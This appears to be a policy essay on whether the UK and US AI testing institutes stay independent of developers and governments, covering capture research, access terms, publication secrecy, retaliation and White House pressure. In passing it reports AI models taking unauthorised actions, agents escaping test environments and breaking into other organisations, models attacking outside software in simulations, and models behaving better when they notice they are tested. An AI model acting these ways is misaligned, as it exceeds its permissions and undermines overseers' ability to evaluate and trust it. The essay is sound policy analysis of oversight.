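| Surviving a developer's displeasure | A developer withdraws access after criticism, or the institute softens its work to keep or regain access |

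Outsiders can check for some kinds of developer influence much more easily than others. A critical report is public, and news of a withheld model tends to leak. But if testers drop an idea for a test because they expect a company to object, nobody outside the institute will hear of it. A public record with no sign of influence is therefore fairly good evidence that developers don't affect what an institute publishes, but poor evidence about whether they affect its choice of tests.

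### What research on capture has found

People who worry about the institutes' independence often fear regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees. Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* defines capture as occurring only when industry influence brings about a policy outcome that harms the public interest. By that standard, a company can lobby hard and get the policy it wants without capture occurring, provided the policy does not harm the public interest.

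The study team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, most of them American. The team approached nobody who then worked for a company building general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, in 15 of the interviews. They named lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in 9, and officials' deference to people with technical or social status in 7.

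Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence companies had. They mainly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Few were interested in the better-known theory that large companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals.

This is useful background but weak evidence about the institutes. The US institute got its first director in the same February, so there was almost nothing to say about it. The sample was small and not random, and the questions concerned lawmaking rather than testing. Control of information is the channel of influence most relevant to the institutes, since developers know far more about their models than officials do and can choose what to disclose. But an institute can partly remedy this by testing models itself. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, the US centre's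 parent agency, so that government relies less on what companies tell it.

Company money has also funded work on access itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) discloses support from Google, one of the companies whose models outsiders want to test. That doesn't make the framework wrong, since a funder does not necessarily get the conclusions it would like. Some of the harshest early criticism of voluntary testing came from a project funded by a British government research programme, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*.

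### Who chooses the tests

That criticism came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. For *Under the radar?* (2024), its researchers interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, academic laboratories and civil society. The researchers concluded that evaluations seemed to meet "corporate needs or academic curiosity" rather than the needs of the public or regulators. They also found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had trouble getting access.

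The Ada Lovelace Institute's post *Safety first?* (2024) explained that commercial incentives lead large technology companies to test a model's performance, and to look for problems that would embarrass the company, before they look for problems that might do more harm to society.

These interviews covered the whole field, including companies' tests of their own models, and took place when the UK institute had been testing unreleased models for only a few months. They are good evidence that companies' interests influence companies' tests, but not that a developer told the institute what to examine. Since then the institute has studied questions that developers would have had no marketing reason to suggest, such as whether an agent will attack outsiders when its task goes badly.

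Developers' influence over the institute's agenda would be harder to detect. The institute concentrates on hacking and biological weapons, which are also among the dangers that developers emphasise most, and does much less on discrimination or labour markets. The companies may have persuaded officials that these risks mattered most, but a security service would worry about anthrax and cyber-attacks without prompting. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a founding document, argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge.

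The clearest narrowing of the institute's remit came from ministers, who announced in February 2025 that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government signed its memorandum with Anthropic that same month and was keen to attract AI investment. No public evidence connects the two decisions, and a wish for good relations with the new Trump administration would explain the change at least as well.

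Developers also limit which tests can be run by deciding what to supply. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained in 2024 that testers could usually prompt a model but not inspect its training data. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company provides one version of a model for testing and sells another. The versions can differ without bad faith. OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.5's safeguards until the government institute evaluating them could no longer properly test the final version.

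Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes a further constraint. A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Under voluntary access, one of the main ways to detect this is to read the model's written reasoning. A developer could make this very hard to study by withholding the reasoning, without asking anyone to drop the question. OpenAI did let the UK institute read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

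No developer is publicly known to have vetoed a test. But testers who know what a company will provide have little reason to design a test that needs more, so they probably plan around the access they expect.

### Whether conclusions went soft

The institute has published critical findings about its main partners, which suggests that it is not protecting them. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions in the July incident, and that OpenAI's Astra attacked outside software in simulations far more often than older models did. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from a Washington think tank, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, found before its release.

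Some of these findings are weaker evidence of independence than others. When the institute reports that a model can complete a 32-step attack on a network, it helps the developer by confirming that its product is powerful, and the developer may be selling that product to cyberdefenders. Reports of broken safeguards or disobedient agents are better evidence, since no customer wants either. Even a report of a broken safeguard can help a company that fixes the problem in time. OpenAI fixed all the GPT-5 weaknesses before release, according to CEPA, and so could present a safer product. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have this benefit when the institute published its results on Mythos 5 and Astra, because both models were already in use.

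The institute published that result 25 days after OpenAI's system card had reported a much lower rate of attacks. The two figures are probably not comparable, but an institute that wanted to please OpenAI could have chosen not to publish the higher one.

Donations don't seem to have led the institute to treat developers more favourably either. OpenAI and Anthropic had both contributed to the Alignment Project, the institute's research fund, before the institute published these findings. Google DeepMind is not a listed donor, yet it has had less bad publicity from the institute than either company, probably because the institute has published less about Google's models.

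In July 2026, Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This shows that both companies were willing to publish the UK institute's findings. The UK institute has more staff and money, so the absence of US findings does not mean that the US centre was lenient.

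The best test of whether the institute was lenient because it relied on the developer would compare its verdict on an unreleased model with that of a tester who did not depend on the developer's goodwill. This comparison is impossible because no such tester gets access to the model.

### Publication and the secret terms

The most legitimate complaint against the present arrangements is the secrecy about whether a developer may cut or block an institute's report, particularly since the UK institute's founding document promised "publicly accountable evaluations".

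A developer with an unrestricted veto is unlikely to have allowed the Mythos 5 report to be published. Long negotiations over the text are also unlikely, because the report appeared at most 34 days after the institute discovered the incident.

Anthropic publicly explained that the model was tested with its safeguards deliberately removed and with internet access, according to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. The institute had disclosed both facts itself, so Anthropic was emphasizing them rather than revealing anything the institute had hidden. This looks like an ordinary disagreement between a tester and a manufacturer.

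The published critical reports don't rule out smaller concessions. A company with the right to check facts could use it to press for softer wording or to request a delay until after a product launch. The institute could also be withholding other findings without outsiders knowing.

### The retaliation question

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute, weeks after the institute had reported on Mythos 5's misconduct. The company may have been punishing the institute for its criticism. If so, this would be the clearest case so far of a developer withholding access in retaliation, and other testers would have good reason to worry that critical findings could affect their own access.

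The order of events is poor evidence for this, because the institute writes about Anthropic's models so often that almost any refusal would have come soon after a finding the company might dislike. The August report was also less of a shock than it seems. ITPro notes that Anthropic had already publicly admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations.

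A grudge against the British would also not explain why everyone else outside the United States went without the model. That included the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is not known to have criticised Mythos 5.

The American government may have been directly involved in the decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, says some Whitehall officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request. This was unconfirmed at the time, and Anthropic declined to comment. Politico reported the White House's request later in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises that report and cites Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that it had complied.

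After the June export controls, Anthropic had strong reasons to go along with such a request. By September it was preparing to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Another order like June's could have ruined the offering, so the company had far more to fear from the White House than from a critical report by a British institute.

The government explanation also has gaps, since the request is undated and the institute tested OpenAI's Astra. Both explanations could be partly true. Anthropic could have sought another exception like the one for Mythos 5, but may not have tried because it still resented the August report.

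A White House request dated before 1 September would make retaliation an unnecessary explanation. Evidence that Anthropic had planned to include the institute, then changed its mind after the August report without hearing from the US government, would strongly support retaliation. Neither has come to light. On the public evidence, American pressure, or caution about it, is the more likely cause, and retaliation is possible but unproven.

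It also matters whether the institute became more timid afterwards. It published the unflattering comparison of Astra with older models on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back its newest models. That is some evidence that it did not become more timid, but the evidence would be stronger if the model had been Anthropic's. The institute's most prominent results since September have also concerned OpenAI.

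British ministers and officials were more careful. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, describes officials playing down the effect of the American request. They knew how exposed they were. The Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models. Making tactful press statements is different from altering test results, but an institute inside the Cabinet Office will have noticed that its department prefers a tactful tone.

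### Pressure from the White House

The best-documented interference with either institute came from the US government rather than a developer. In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out the President's new executive order on testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

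The stated reason for the halt should have stopped applying within about two months, since the administration finished the order's testing framework by its August deadline. But the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing. At least one finding has become public since June, but it was unlikely to draw objections in Washington because it showed the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailing its American rivals.

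Control over the centre's staff has also moved. The Information, a technology news site, reported that three senior officials from the centre would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month the administration removed Collin Burns. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making.

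Two former officials told the Associated Press that the new reporting line was informal. According to the AP, critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that a small office might gain influence, and perhaps money, from being nearer to the President. The second view has some merit, because independence had not brought the centre much influence. Transformer reported that the centre appeared to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls, but that its results seemed to have had little effect on the decision.

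More influence would not make up for publishing nothing, however. An adviser to the President can be useful without publishing, but outsiders then cannot check whether the advice was honest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". In August, five Democratic senators had similarly complained of a "black-box" process for restricting models and called for rules in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

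OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's technical ability. This support invites suspicion because the centre tests OpenAI's models. The Hindustan Times report suggests a self-interested motive, since security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. OpenAI may have preferred a civilian office that it knew and that could not block a launch.

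Wei and colleagues define company support as capture only if it leads to a worse result for the public. More money for an office with $10 million a year would probably lead to a better one. The White House stopped the centre from publishing while OpenAI was trying to preserve the centre's role, so developers did not silence it. Companies could still benefit from the centre's silence, because if it has found something alarming in a model since June, the developer has had no bad headlines from it.

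### What happened at other regulators

Many regulators depend on the firms they oversee, and researchers have measured the effects at some of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the FDA has aimed to finish most reviews by a deadline. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing human medicines. Before Congress renews the fees every five years, the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry.

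Reviews became much faster, but whether they became worse is disputed. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist whose work Wei and colleagues drew on to define capture, studied the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, they found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more than five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain, and the FDA challenged the data.

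The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues looked at the whole scheme in the same year. By their estimate, the fees did more good than harm, because patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe.

If Carpenter and his colleagues were right, the damage came from the timetable that the FDA had accepted in return for fees. That should worry the AI institutes more than the fees do. Their timetable is tighter, sometimes only a week, and the developer sets it, so even honest testers can miss something.

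The FDA has a large advantage over the institutes because it can refuse to approve a drug, and a company that wants to sell the drug in the United States can't respond by withholding it from the FDA.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to a direct test of dependence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

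Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The result is still strong evidence that inspectors distort their findings when the firms they inspect can choose and pay them, and that this can be fixed.

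The comparison fits private evaluators better than public institutes, because developers don't choose the institutes or pay their staff. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have promoted outside evaluation firms, but the companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out. According to Transformer, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would require large developers to use a private auditor licensed by the US centre. If developers could pick the auditor and negotiate the fee, the bill would reproduce the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

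### Remedies

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a legal right of access to models, their training data and their documentation. Britain could make this access a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people. Such a right would mainly protect an institute from retaliation, since a developer that disliked a report could no longer respond by withholding its next model. It would do little about an order from the US government or a developer whose engineers stopped being helpful.

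The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a power to block dangerous releases and argues that testing is meaningful only with one. That overstates the case, because developers have repeatedly fixed weaknesses that the institutes reported without being legally required to. A power to block would also give companies a much stronger reason to influence the institute's conclusions, because a bad result could then block a product launch.

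A right of access is of little use unless the law specifies the model version, the time allowed and whether testers may read the model's reasoning. Otherwise, a company could comply by giving testers brief access to an old version. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act required developers to assess risks but did not set minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

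It should also protect the testers' secrets. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that existing methods do not adequately protect evaluators' privacy. If a developer can see the questions, it can train its next model on them, and later scores will mean little. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. An institute could use these methods without a new law, if they were practical and a developer agreed.

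Guaranteed publication would address the weakest part of the present system. The institutes could start by publishing whatever their agreements say about a developer's right to review reports, which would reveal nothing about weapons. A stronger rule would require them to publish a summary of every pre-release test within a fixed period, with someone other than the developer deciding what to remove for security reasons.

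A tradition of independence can offer little protection when an administration dislikes an agency's findings, as a US case from 2025 shows. The Energy Information Administration is an independent statistical agency inside the Department of Energy. Its officials feared that a forecast of rapid growth in renewable energy would annoy the new government, according to Salon's *The latest Trump and DOGE casualty* (2025). They cancelled the usual presentation and deleted the 53-page draft analysis, but still posted the data tables. No one is reported to have ordered this.

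CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reports that political appointees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held back three bird flu studies from a journal that had been independent for decades. A duty to publish would therefore have to cover the analysis as well as the data, and set a deadline. Even then, officials who wanted to avoid trouble could write an uninformative report. Giving the US centre a basis in law would not by itself require it to publish.

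Compulsory fees are the most familiar remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and that drug and finance companies help to pay for theirs. Fees would do little to reduce the UK institute's dependence on developers, because it relies on them for access rather than money. The US centre has more to gain, because even a modest levy on the largest developers could multiply its budget. The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should set the amount itself and make no promises about the speed of testing. Otherwise the companies could regularly bargain over how their tester works.

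Limits on later employment would address the conflict of interest that arises when a tester hopes for a job at the company whose model she is testing. Wei and colleagues recommend stronger rules on moves between government and industry, and better enforcement. One of their interviewees said that government ethics offices often knew too little about AI companies to review conflicts properly. But they warn that governments need people who understand the industry, and that a long ban would drive many of them away.

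Under the middle assumptions used earlier, a researcher already gives up about £190,000 a year to work at the UK institute, and a one-year ban on joining a developer could cost her about the same again when she left. A narrower rule would cost researchers less. It could require testers to declare any job talks with a developer and not work on its models until the talks end, as American law already broadly requires. The institute could also publish how often this happens.
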